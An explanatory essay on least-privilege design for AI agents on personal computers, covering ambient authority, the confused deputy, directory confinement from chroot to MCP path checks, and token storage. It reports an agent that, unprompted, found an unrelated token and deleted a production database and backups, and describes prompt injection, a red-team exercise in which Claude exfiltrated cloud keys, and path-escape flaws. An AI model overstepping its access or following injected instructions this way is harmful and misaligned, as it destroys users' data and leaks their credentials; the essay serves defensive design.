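# Least-privilege design for AI agents with access to local files, mail and credentials

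## What an agent on a personal computer can reach

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. On a personal computer, those tools read and change files, run commands, search the web and send messages. Least-privilege design means giving the agent only the access its task needs. Operating systems offer limited help because they mostly separate one user's data from another's, and an agent runs with its user's permissions.

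Suppose a freelance developer asks an agent to match the invoices in a folder on her laptop to the messages in her mailbox, and to draft a reminder for each unpaid one. The same laptop holds the keys to her cloud account, the SSH keys she uses to log in to remote servers, and a project's .env file, a plain text settings file where developers often keep database passwords. If she starts the agent in the ordinary way, it can read all of these, even though the invoice job needs none of them.

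### The loop of model and tool calls

The model takes in text and puts out text, and a program around it carries out every action on the laptop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run one function, such as reading a file. The program runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model may make hundreds of calls before it ends the cycle by writing a message to the user.

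Some tools come with the agent, and users add others, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024 for connecting models to tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, created by February 2026, and reports that a growing share of them act on the world.

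For the invoices, the agent might list the folder, open the first invoice, search the mailbox for the client's name, read three messages, and open the second invoice. The model chooses all of these steps after the developer writes a one-sentence instruction.

When an agent reads a file through a tool call, the file's contents become part of the next prompt and are sent to wherever the model runs, normally the provider's servers. In Bolin's example, the agent reads a project's README file, and the next request to OpenAI's interface contains the README's text. Codex sends the whole conversation again with each request so that OpenAI's server need not store it in between. A key that the agent reads at its third step is therefore sent with every later request until Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version. The contents can stay on the user's machine if the model runs there too,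 and *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026) lists a local address among the places to which Codex can send its requests.

How long the provider keeps the text depends on the contract. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Anthropic's *Data usage* lists a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers and five years for consumers who let the company train on their data, with zero retention available to some enterprise customers. Claude Code also saves every message, tool call and result in a plaintext transcript on the user's disk, which it keeps for 30 days by default. If the agent opens the .env file once, the transcript will also contain those passwords.

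When an agent reads a file, that is already a kind of disclosure to the model's provider, even without an attack. A developer may be content for her provider to see her invoices, but she probably never meant to show it her cloud keys.

### Access that comes with the account

The agent can open the cloud keys because it runs under the user's account. When a user starts a program, the operating system checks each of the program's file requests against the account's rights, regardless of the program's purpose. Access that a program has because of the account it runs under, without having asked for it, is called ambient authority.

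The security vendor Netwrix explains in *AI agents can inherit local admin rights* (2026) that a new Windows process inherits the rights of the process that launched it and passes them on to every helper it starts. Windows has no separate tier for AI, so an agent started by an administrator has administrator rights.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can access files in the directory where the user starts it, and files elsewhere with the user's permission. It can also use the terminal: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Terminal access largely removes the directory limit, since a command can print a file from anywhere on the disk, subject to any approval the user's settings require. *Claude --dangerously-skip-permissions*, a guide to running the agent without those approvals, lists what the agent can then reach on a laptop in daily use: the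 folders that hold SSH and Amazon cloud keys, browser profiles, and every code repository on the machine. Browser profiles can expose mail because they hold the session cookies that keep a webmail account logged in. If the developer has already logged in to her cloud provider's command-line tool, the agent can run it without needing a key.

A text editor has the same reach as an agent, but few people worry about it. The editor's code is fixed, others can inspect it, and it contains no step that opens the SSH folder, whereas an agent's next action depends on text it has just read.

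### Least privilege and the confused deputy

This arrangement breaks the principle of least privilege, one of the design principles Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) reprints the passage, which gives two reasons for the rule, neither of which assumes an attacker. The main reason is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended or improper uses of a privilege less likely.

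Saltzer and Schroeder also defined confinement, which means letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release them. The distinction between access and release is useful for agents but awkward to apply when the model is remote, because the agent sends whatever it reads to whoever runs the model.

The second old idea explains how a program with legitimate access comes to misuse it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, collected statistics on its own use, and the operators let it write to the system directory where it was stored so that it could save them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating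 system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy then considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. The compiler can't block writes outside the user's own directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't block writes to the system directory either, because that directory's name didn't exist when the programmer wrote the code, and some users may legitimately write there. A check for the billing file's name would protect only one of several sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler held authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write.

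He favoured capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable token that both names an object and proves the holder's right to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and each user would give it another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give, so the compiler would never need to check whether a file name was allowed.

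An agent with a mailbox is in much the same position as the compiler at Tymshare, but it is easier to attack. It holds the developer's authority and reads text from anyone who has her address. If a message contains an instruction, the model may follow it as if she had typed it, which is called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a variant of Hardy's problem, in which untrusted content borrows the human user's authority, and they point out that an inbox is both something the agent has permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. An attacker only has to send an email, whereas the troublemaker at Tymshare needed an account and had to run the compiler himself.

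*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt injection to a long series of flaws that arise when computers keep code and data in the same place. The boundary between code and data is even less clear for a language model, since any text it reads can steer what it does next. An attacker therefore doesn't need to find the one input where the program accepts a file name.

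*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) shows why training a model to ignore instructions in anything but its user's own words would break the product. An agent learns how to use a tool by reading documentation written by a third party. An agent asked to summarise one bug report may discover that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both. The paper distinguishes this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor means of establishing where text came from.

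### Three sources of harm

An agent can misuse its access even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

Some users mean harm, but more are careless and run destructive commands they don't understand. Others are tricked. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague by email to start Claude Code with a ready-made prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to read the file of Amazon cloud keys and send its contents to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The case borders on an outside attack, since someone other than the user wrote the prompt, but the model had nothing odd to detect because the user had typed the request. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's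 environment are effective in such a case.

A model can also overstep without anyone prompting it to. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in a test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, when it hit a credential mismatch. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that, without asking, the agent searched unrelated files, found a token for the company's hosting service and deleted the production database and its backups. The founder, Jer Crane, says in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that his company created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete anything. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. The account is Crane's, and parts of it rest on the agent's own later explanation, which is poor evidence of why it acted. Even without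 that explanation, the agent clearly had too much access. It could read a file unrelated to its job, and the token in that file allowed far more than its purpose required.

Better models may not solve this problem. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

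Outside attackers use both prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model. Models have become much harder to inject, but an attacker who can send email can make a hundred attempts. Anthropic says that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

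Training and filters make it less likely that something goes wrong, and least privilege limits the damage when something does. If an agent cannot access a key, it cannot leak it, whether the user, the model itself or an outsider prompted the attempt.

### Why the task's needs resist a list

It is harder to list in advance what an agent may touch than to do so for an ordinary program. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose permissions from a menu and show them to the user at installation, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, because its task comes from the user's instructions and each new instruction may ask for something different.

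In one example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in the user's session. Nobody could have written this policy before the user made the request. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change. The safe course is to wipe the agent's memory of the conversation and work out a new policy from the new request, but this loses everything useful in that memory. If the agent keeps the memory, text that strangers wrote may influence the new policy.

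The access an agent needs also changes within a single task. Zhang and colleagues argue that static, hand-written access rules soon become inadequate because an agent's plan changes as it learns new facts. This ability to adapt is largely what people want from an agent. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that they don't need to specify which files to read or which commands to run. To list every file in advance, a user would have to do a good part of the job themselves.

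The developer can still set a rough outer limit on her agent's access, even though she can't say exactly which messages it will have to read. A client may pay from a different address, or an invoice may refer to a contract in another folder. But she can say with confidence that the job requires reading the invoices, reading some mail and writing drafts, and that it will never require her SSH keys, her cloud keys or the .env file. A limit like this would have kept the PocketOS agent away from the token. It would not be enough on its own, because the agent's needs can change during the job. If she reviews the drafts and types "fine, send them", the agent needs a permission it did not need a minute earlier, and the conversation in which it gets that permission already contains whatever her correspondents chose to write.

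## Confining file access to chosen directories, from chroot to mid-2025

Directory scoping lets the developer limit the agent to a folder she names, such as the one that holds her invoices, and everything inside it. The idea is much older than AI agents. Unix has had a call that appears to do this, chroot, since 1979, although its maintainers advise against using it for security.

### What chroot changes and what it leaves alone

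When a program opens /home/anna/invoices/march.pdf, the kernel (the core of the operating system) starts at the root directory, "/", and follows the names in the path one at a time. The chroot ("change root") call gives a process a different root directory. If a file server calls chroot on /srv/ftp and then tries to open /etc/passwd, the kernel looks for /srv/ftp/etc/passwd. Every process the server starts afterwards inherits the new root.

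*Chroot Origins*, a blog post, traces the chroot call through the code of old Unix releases to Seventh Edition Unix, which Bell Labs released in 1979. It also corrects the belief that Bill Joy added chroot at Berkeley in 1982. The original code is a single statement that records a new starting directory if the caller is the administrator.

Linux's chroot call still "changes an ingredient in the pathname resolution process and does nothing else", according to its manual page, *chroot(2)*. Files and folders that the process opened before the call stay open, even if they lie outside the new root, because the kernel doesn't look up a path again once a file is open. The working directory, where the kernel starts when a path doesn't begin with "/", also stays the same, so it may be outside the new root. If someone moves a folder out of the new root while a process is working in it, the process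 can reach the rest of the disk from there.

Since chroot only affects paths, a process with a changed root can still observe and interfere with other programs and use the network. A process running as administrator also keeps its powers. Edge (2007), in *What chroot() is really for*, points out that each new call to chroot replaces the previous root. Anyone with the right to call chroot can therefore also get out of it.

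Edge wrote after an argument on the Linux kernel mailing list about a patch that would have moved the working directory inside the new root. Cox (2007), in *Re: Chroot bug*, told the patch's supporters that chroot "is not and never has been a security tool". The patch would have violated the POSIX standard and broken many existing programs for little gain, because an administrator has many other ways to reach a file. Linus Torvalds was milder, and Linux Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News* quotes him as saying that chroot can still be useful as one small part of a bigger design, such as a virtual machine.

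The objection applies mostly to programs with administrator rights. Edge accepts that chroot can confine a server program that runs without those rights, as long as an intruder has no way to gain them. Many agents also run without administrator rights, but confining them with chroot would be clumsy. On Linux, only a privileged process can call chroot, and the agent could then run only the programs inside the folder. The developer would have to copy a shell and its libraries into the folder with her invoices and keep those copies up to date, a burden Edge also mentions for servers.

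### FreeBSD jails

In the 1990s, web hosting companies wanted to let each customer administer a server without access to other customers' files. Chroot couldn't do this because it doesn't confine administrators. FreeBSD, a free version of Unix, added a system call named jail in 2000. *Jails*, by Kamp and Watson, described its design that May.

A jail starts with a chroot and adds further restrictions. Processes inside can't see or signal processes outside, the kernel limits each jail to a single network address, and no process can leave its jail. Kamp and Watson also had to fix chroot itself. People had found three classes of escape from it over the years, all possible because the kernel did too little to enforce the new root.

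Limiting the administrator was tedious. Kamp and Watson reviewed about 260 places where the FreeBSD kernel checks for administrator rights, and they let a jailed administrator through at only about 35 of them. A jailed administrator gets no privilege unless somebody has deliberately allowed it. This default matters as much as the count, because even kernel code written without jails in mind will deny the request.

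FreeBSD's current *CHROOT(2)* manual page recommends jails for complete isolation. But a jail still allows communication through permitted channels, and two jailed processes can exchange data over the network. A jailed agent with access to the invoices and a network connection could send the invoices to a stranger.

### A folder limit inside the tool

When developers describe an agent tool's folder limit as "chroot-style", they mean that it is supposed to confine file access much as chroot does. However, the tool's own code enforces the limit, not the kernel. The code compares the path in each tool call with a list of allowed folders and returns an error if the path lies outside them. The kernel applies only its usual check of the account's permissions, which allow access to the developer's SSH keys. If the tool's comparison is wrong, no other check will catch the mistake.

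The standard example is the filesystem server that the MCP project publishes as a reference implementation for other developers to learn from. According to Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a copy of the server's README, a model can use it to read, write, move and search for files, look up their size and dates, and create, list and delete folders. The user names the allowed folders on the command line when starting the server, or the client (the agent's side of an MCP connection) can supply them through a feature called roots.

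According to a second copy of the README, hosted by crypto-deploy, the server needs at least one allowed folder to operate and restricts every file operation to the folders on its list. When the client reports that its roots have changed, the server requests the new ones and replaces its list with them. A client that supports roots can therefore substitute a wider folder for the one the developer typed on the command line.

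Roots restrict this server because its programmers wrote code to enforce them. They don't restrict MCP servers in general, although the specification was once easy to misread on this point. In the June 2025 version, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project described roots as the boundaries within which servers can operate, but the detailed rules only recommended that servers respect those boundaries, using the standards term "SHOULD" rather than "MUST", which would have made it a requirement.

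The word is weaker because, as the Model Context Protocol (2024) documentation explains, a server runs code that the client cannot control, so the client cannot restrict it to a list of folders. The documentation recommends roots for preventing accidents with servers that the user already trusts, and says that they are not a security boundary.

In the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) defines roots as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and deprecates them, so new software should not adopt them and a later version may drop them. The proposal, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate roots sampling and logging*, gives low adoption as a reason. Developers should now pass folders to a server as tool parameters or in its configuration. Each server's own code must still enforce the limits, so the correctness of that code matters a good deal.

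### Checking a path

Many mistakes in checking paths come from treating the check as a comparison of two pieces of text. Suppose a user allows her agent to use /data/work and keeps /data/work-private for herself. The work folder contains a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another path, called "archive", which leads to the private folder. Another link, /srv/invoices, leads to the work folder.

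| Path in the tool call | Where it leads | Does the text begin with "/data/work"? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| /data/work/march.pdf | /data/work/march.pdf | Yes | Allow |
| /data/work-private/tax.pdf | /data/work-private/tax.pdf | Yes | Refuse |
| /data/work/../work-private/tax.pdf | /data/work-private/tax.pdf | Yes | Refuse |
| /data/work/archive/tax.pdf | /data/work-private/tax.pdf | Yes | Refuse |
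| /srv/invoices/march.pdf | /data/work/march.pdf | No | Allow |

A check that only tests whether the text begins with "/data/work" handles one of these five correctly. It allows access to the private folder in three ways and refuses a file the user meant to share.

A correct check first makes the path absolute by writing it out in full from the root, with no shorthand. The location of "march.pdf" depends on which folder the tool starts from, and ".." stands for the parent of whatever comes before it. Once written out in full, the path requested in the third row is plainly in the private folder.

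Next the tool resolves every symbolic link in the requested path, including links to folders in the middle of it. Most programming languages have a function for this, usually called realpath, which returns a file's actual location. The tool must also resolve the paths of the allowed folders. On a Mac, for instance, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp, so a tool that resolves only the requested path will refuse files in /tmp even if the user has allowed that folder.

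New files are harder to check because realpath fails on a path that doesn't exist yet. If the code responds by skipping link resolution, the tool can follow a link and create a file outside the allowed folder. Another filesystem server, listed on Glama, avoids this, according to its README, by walking up the path to the nearest existing folder, resolving that folder, and basing its decision on the result. The README also claims that most filesystem servers only compare text prefixes, but it is promoting a rival product, so the claim may be exaggerated.

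When a tool searches a folder, it also has to check each entry as it reaches it. Checking only the starting folder would miss a link three levels down that leads outside the allowed directories.

Once both paths are in their final form, the tool compares them name by name. The allowed folder is "data", "work", and the private folder is "data", "work-private". The second names differ, so the private folder is outside the allowed one, even though "work-private" begins with "work". Programmers often get the same result by adding a slash to the end of the allowed path before comparing text, because "/data/work-private" does not begin with "/data/work/". The slash alone would not help with the third and fourth rows of the table, where the path does begin with "/data/work/" but leads outside the folder.

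*MCP-FS-01* in the MCP Security Standard, a draft set of requirements for MCP servers, calls for this kind of path resolution in every tool that touches files. *MCP-FS-02* requires servers to resolve links before they validate a path, and covers directory listings and file details as well as reading and writing. It also calls for the programmer to test that the server refuses a link to a system file. This test is sensible because a faulty path check can appear to work if it has never been tested with a hostile link.

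### The gap between checking and opening

After the comparison, the tool has to open the same file that it checked. This can be difficult because the system looks up a path each time it is used, and two lookups of the same path can lead to different files.

A tool should open the exact path it approved, because checking the resolved path and then opening the original one can let it reach files outside the allowed directory. Suppose /data/work/archive is a symbolic link to a private folder in /data. If the tool resolves /data/work/archive/../notes.txt as text, "archive/.." cancels out, leaving /data/work/notes.txt, which is allowed. But the kernel follows the link before going up a level, so it opens /data/notes.txt, which is outside.

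Even then, the path can change between the check and the opening of the file. The tool resolves the path to check where it leads, but when it opens the file a fraction of a second later, the kernel follows the path again from the start. If another process has replaced one of the folders with a link in between, the kernel follows the link and the tool opens a file that it never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The interval is short, but an attacker who can keep changing the folder can try repeatedly.

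The remedy is for the tool to open the allowed folder once, at startup, and keep the handle, a reference to the folder itself that does not depend on its name. For each request, the tool has the kernel open the rest of the path relative to that handle instead of using the full path. Linux has had a call for this, openat2, since 2020, with an option that makes the kernel reject the request if any part of the path leads out of the starting folder. The kernel checks and opens the path in one operation, so nothing can be swapped between the two steps. On systems without such a call, the tool can go down one folder at a time, opening each relative to the last and refusing any links.

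The Linux option also rejects links whose target is written as a full path from the root, even when the target is inside the allowed folder, so some harmless links stop working.

Exploiting the gap requires a process on the machine that can change the folder at the right moment. An agent with an unrestricted shell can run such a process, but it could also use the shell to read the private file directly. The gap is more serious when the file tool is meant to be the agent's only access to the disk and another program, such as one that syncs a shared folder, lets outsiders change the folder's contents.

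### The flaws of July 2025

The reference filesystem server had failed in more basic ways. On 1 July 2025 its maintainers published advisories disclosing two flaws, both now listed in the CVE catalogue of public software vulnerabilities. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate had reported both on 30 March.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the server could give access to unintended files when their path began with the same text as an allowed folder. The check compared characters when it should have compared whole folder names. People often give neighbouring folders names like "project" and "project-backup", so even without an attacker, an agent allowed into the first could have reached the second by guessing a path wrongly.

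In CVE-2025-53109, the server mishandled symbolic links, so a link inside an allowed folder could give access to files outside it (GitLab, 2025). The title of GitLab's advisory attributes the flaw to both prefix matching and link handling, so the two errors overlapped. The GCVE (2025) record classifies the flaw under the standard category of improper link resolution before file access.

To exploit this flaw, an attacker needs a suitable link in the allowed folder, and the README lists no tool for creating one. But links can arrive in a code repository, an unpacked archive or a shared folder, so an agent that works on other people's files will probably encounter one eventually.

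The advisories all recommend upgrading to version 2025.7.1, but the version numbers they give differ slightly because the project switched to numbering releases by date. Fluid Attacks' *CVE 2025 53109* (2025) gives the fullest range for the link flaw, covering every release up to 0.6.2 and every dated release from 2025.1.14 until the repair. GitLab lists the first safe version in the old series as 0.6.3, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists it as 0.6.4. The discrepancy doesn't affect users on 2025.7.1 or later. The maintainers repaired the two flaws in separate code changes. The server now resolves each path to its real location before comparing it with the allowed folders, and does the same for each entry it finds while searching subfolders.

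OSV lists the link flaw's severity as 7.3 out of 10. The detailed score rates the loss of confidentiality as none for the server itself and high for the systems around it, which fits a tool meant to keep a model out of the rest of the disk. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, but it made that assessment twenty minutes after the CVE record appeared, so the assessment is weak evidence about later exploitation.

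Programmers had known about colliding prefixes and stray links for decades, yet both flaws appeared in the MCP project's example program. In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic was still warning builders that they must resolve links before validating a path, because otherwise a link inside an authorised folder can point outside it and let the agent escape. This is the right order for the first three stages of the check, but it does not by itself close the gap in time, because the path can still change after the tool validates it and before the tool opens it.

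### What a correct check leaves open

Even if the reference server now correctly checks every path it receives, shell commands bypass it. The folder limit therefore applies only when the model uses the file tool, and the model may switch to the shell for an innocent reason, such as an error message from the file tool.

A second MCP server causes the same problem. Each local server normally runs as its own process under the user's account, and one server's list of folders does not restrict another. Anthropic ran into this with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared with it. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine and onto the user's own system because they were hard to audit and liable to break when the virtual machine updated, and some needed a local database that it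 could not reach. The company now treats these servers like any other software the user installs and lets administrators decide which to permit. So a Cowork user who shares only her invoices has limited the code that Cowork runs, but not a local mail or database server that she has added. Only the kernel or a virtual machine can limit every process the agent starts, as discussed in "Sandboxes enforced by the operating system, from October 2025".

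The path check also treats every file in the folder alike. If the developer starts a coding agent in her project folder, the check will correctly approve a request to read the .env file there, which holds the database passwords. Anthropic similarly concedes that a compromised Claude in Cowork could still damage whatever is in the shared folder. Deny rules can forbid particular files inside an allowed folder, although these rules later had a symbolic-link flaw of their own.

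How much a folder limit protects also depends on which folder the user shares. The sample configuration in Playbooks' *Readonly Filesystem MCP Server*, a setup guide for a variant of the reference server, shares the user's entire Desktop. Many people keep years of downloads, scanned passports and half-finished tax returns there, so a user who copies the sample has a working folder limit that protects very little of what she cares about.

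A user who has had to restart her agent twice to add another folder will be tempted to share her whole home directory the third time. Kamp and Watson had seen administrators do the equivalent with detailed access controls, and described one of the resulting policies as "all doors open as it's too much trouble". Anthropic lets companies restrict which folders their employees can share with Cowork, through the same software that manages other settings on work laptops. This helps prevent the worst choices, but an administrator who has never seen the employee's task can only set broad limits.

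Users can also limit what the agent can do within a folder. Cowork offers three modes for a shared folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The invoice job needs only read-only access, because the agent reads the invoices and puts its drafts in the mailbox. In this mode, a confused or hijacked agent cannot change an amount or delete records in the folder.

A read-only restriction should apply to the folder itself, not just to one tool. The server in the Playbooks guide is read-only because it offers tools for reading, listing and searching but none for writing, which does not prevent writes through a shell. When a virtual machine shares a folder in read-only mode, the restriction covers every program inside the machine. The reference server's tool labels are weaker than either. They mark each tool as read-only or destructive so that a client can, for example, ask the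 user before a destructive call, but they are only hints and do not block any calls.

Read-only access does not keep files secret, and for some files being read is a greater danger than being changed. Kamp and Watson give the example of a backup program that may read any file on a system but has no other special rights. Since the system's keys are in files, the program can in effect log in as any user. An agent with read-only access to the developer's SSH folder poses a similar risk, because anyone who obtains a copy of her keys can use them.

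The mode without deletion suits jobs in which the agent has to create or edit files. It guards against a common accident, a clean-up command that matches more files than the user expected. The agent can still overwrite files, though, and if it replaces a spreadsheet with an empty one, the contents are lost unless the user has a backup. For the most important files, it is safer to share the originals read-only and give the agent a separate folder for its output.

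## Storing tokens in files, environment variables and system keychains, 2025 to 2026

Suppose the developer also wants her agent to read bug reports on GitHub. She installs an MCP server for GitHub, creates an access token on GitHub's website and gives it to the server. GitHub accepts the token from anyone who presents it, so anyone who can read the token can use it, and keeping it in a read-only file doesn't protect it. The server needs the token every time it starts, so some program has to store it.

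In 2025 and 2026, most tools stored tokens in a plaintext file, an environment variable or the operating system's keychain. For each, it matters who else can read the token, which could be another person with an account on the same computer, another program running under the developer's account, the agent's shell, a backup service or a thief who has the disk.

A program that signs in through a browser still has to store a token. The browser login uses OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access to an account elsewhere. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext*, by a maker of secret-storage software, points out that OAuth covers how a program obtains and renews a token but not where it keeps the token between uses.

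OAuth access tokens expire. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) gives the lifetime of a Claude access token as about 60 minutes. The refresh token stored beside it lasts much longer and can obtain new access tokens, so it is more valuable to a thief. Anthropic replaces each refresh token when it is used, which may eventually log out the owner or the thief, but the thief's first use of the stolen token still works.

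### Plaintext configuration files

An MCP server usually receives its token from the host application, such as Claude Desktop. The host reads a configuration file that lists the servers, starts each one, and passes it the token as a command-line argument or an environment variable. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in April 2025, describes this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab.

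On Unix systems, file mode 0600 lets only the owner read and write a file, while 0644 also lets everyone else read it. Trail of Bits found that Claude Desktop's configuration file on macOS and the conversation logs of two coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, had mode 0644. The logs can contain keys because some users paste a key into the chat for the model to pass to the server.

Trail of Bits may overstate the danger from other users, because it shows the permissions of the files but not of the folders above them. To open a file, a program also needs permission to pass through every folder above it, and macOS normally blocks other ordinary accounts from a user's Library folder, where Claude Desktop keeps its configuration.

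A community-built server for the design tool Figma saved the user's token with a function that by default requests permission for everyone to read and write the file. Many systems remove the write permission automatically, but where it remains, another user could replace the token with one for their own Figma account. The victim would then unknowingly save her designs to that account.

Mode 0600 fixes both problems on an ordinary Unix system but fails on Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs inside Windows. Netwrix found that files on the Windows drive appear there with mode 0777, which gives every Linux account full access, even if Windows restricts the files to one user.

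Most laptops have only one user, so another program running under that user's account is more likely to read a token file than another user is. Mode 0600 does not stop such a program because the operating system treats it as the file's owner. IronClaw, a personal assistant agent, has an optional setting that makes it read the login file of OpenAI's Codex and use the credentials inside, which saves the user from logging in twice. Malware or the shell of the user's agent, running under the same account, could read that file without any such setting.

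Backups and synchronisation copy a token file to places where its permissions no longer apply. Trail of Bits warns about backup tools that upload configuration files to cloud storage. Netwrix cites Cline, a coding agent that runs as an extension of the editor VS Code. Cline keeps the settings for its MCP servers in a plaintext file, and VS Code uploads that file to the cloud if the user turns on Settings Sync.

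Version control can also leak tokens. Claude Code reads a project's MCP server settings from .mcp.json, a file in the top folder that teams are supposed to commit to their shared repository so that everyone has the same servers. If a developer commits the file with a token in it, the token stays in the repository's history even after she deletes it from the file.

A thief who steals the disk can read tokens in a plaintext file unless the user has encrypted the whole disk. Disk encryption protects tokens on a laptop that is switched off, wherever programs store them. It does not restrict what programs can read while the user is logged in.

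For the 2025 study *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro collected the source code of 19,402 MCP servers. They found that 9,294 of them, or 48%, came with a recommendation to store secrets in a .env file. The alternative they describe, typing the secrets into a plaintext JSON configuration file, is no safer.

The 48% is the share of published servers whose makers recommend storing credentials in plaintext, and many published servers may have few users. Netwrix later restated it as "almost half of MCP servers store credentials in plaintext", which goes further than the study did. Users can ignore the recommendation, and some may keep tokens in plaintext files even when a server's makers recommend something else.

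The second study, by Astrix Security, covered more than 5,200 open-source servers. According to ReversingLabs, Astrix found that 88% of them needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys, and only 8.3% supported OAuth. ReversingLabs also says that 79% kept keys in environment variables, but it isn't clear whether that means 79% of all the servers or only of those that use keys. The two studies don't conflict, because many programs load a .env file into environment variables when they start.

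Trend Micro and Astrix sell security products, so they have an interest in finding a problem. But their counts come from public code, and Trail of Bits had seen the same practices in servers from well-known companies.

### Many tokens in one file

An MCP configuration file tends to accumulate tokens because each server's entry includes its own secret. A developer might start with GitHub, then add Slack, her company's cloud account and a client's database. Oliveira and Fiser call these files "the new .env file" because they hold the secrets for every data source connected to the model.

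When the four services keep their tokens in one file, a program that reads it gets all four tokens, rather than the one it would get if each were stored separately. Each added entry may also raise the chance that somebody reads the file, since the developer has more reasons to edit it, copy it to a new laptop or send it to a colleague who wants the same set-up.

The agent itself is likely to read the configuration file. If the Slack server stops working and the developer tells her agent to fix it, the sensible first step is to open that file, which sends the database password and the cloud token to the model's provider along with the broken Slack entry.

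Claude Code's Remote Control feature lets a user direct a session on her computer from a phone or browser. Netwrix warns that a thief with her Claude Code login tokens could also take over an active session and give the agent instructions, which it might run on her machine without asking if she has turned off permission prompts. Netwrix reports no case of this attack.

### Environment variables

The usual advice is to replace the token in the configuration file with a reference to it. Netwrix recommends writing "${GITHUB_TOKEN}", which makes the host application look up the environment variable GITHUB_TOKEN. An environment variable is a named piece of text, such as the user's language or the location of her home folder, that the operating system gives a program when it starts.

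When one program starts another, the new program normally inherits a copy of all the first program's environment variables. According to an article on DEV Community, this means that if a user's shell has an API key in its environment, so does every command Claude Code runs. The article describes this as ordinary Unix behaviour, not a fault in Claude Code.

Putting a reference to an environment variable in the configuration file, instead of the token itself, protects the token from anyone who copies the file, but it can expose the token to more programs. If the token is typed into GitHub's entry, the host passes it only to the GitHub server. If the entry refers to a variable, the developer has to set that variable before she starts the host, and the agent's shell, the Slack server and any package the agent installs may inherit it too. A command that prints the environment, which people often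 run to diagnose a fault, will then put the token in the conversation.

Many people set the environment variable that holds a token in a shell start-up file or a .env file, so the token is still on the disk in plaintext. Rules that stop an agent from opening .env files help protect the copy in the .env file, but not one already in the environment.

On Linux, programs running under the same account can generally read each other's environment variables, but an ordinary user can't read those of another user's program. Two security executives quoted by ReversingLabs say that any process on the machine can read environment variables, which is too broad for Linux. Command-line arguments are more exposed, because any user on a standard Linux system can see them by listing the running processes. A host that has to pass a token to a server should therefore use an environment variable rather than an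 argument.

Environment variables can also end up in logs. For example, a build script that prints its settings will print any secrets among them. One of the executives also mentions crash dumps, the files a system saves when a program fails. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, July 2026) explains that Codex saves snapshots of the user's shell to disk, and that these snapshots can contain secrets from the environment in plaintext. A user who chose environment variables to keep her keys out of files could therefore still have them stored in a file.

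### Removing secrets before a command starts

An agent can leave secrets out of the environment it gives to each command. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Codex's setting for this, shell_environment_policy, as a series of filters. The user first chooses whether commands inherit every variable, a small core set or none. A standard filter can then remove variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. Next, Codex applies the user's own exclusions, then any list of permitted names, and finally any values the user has set explicitly.

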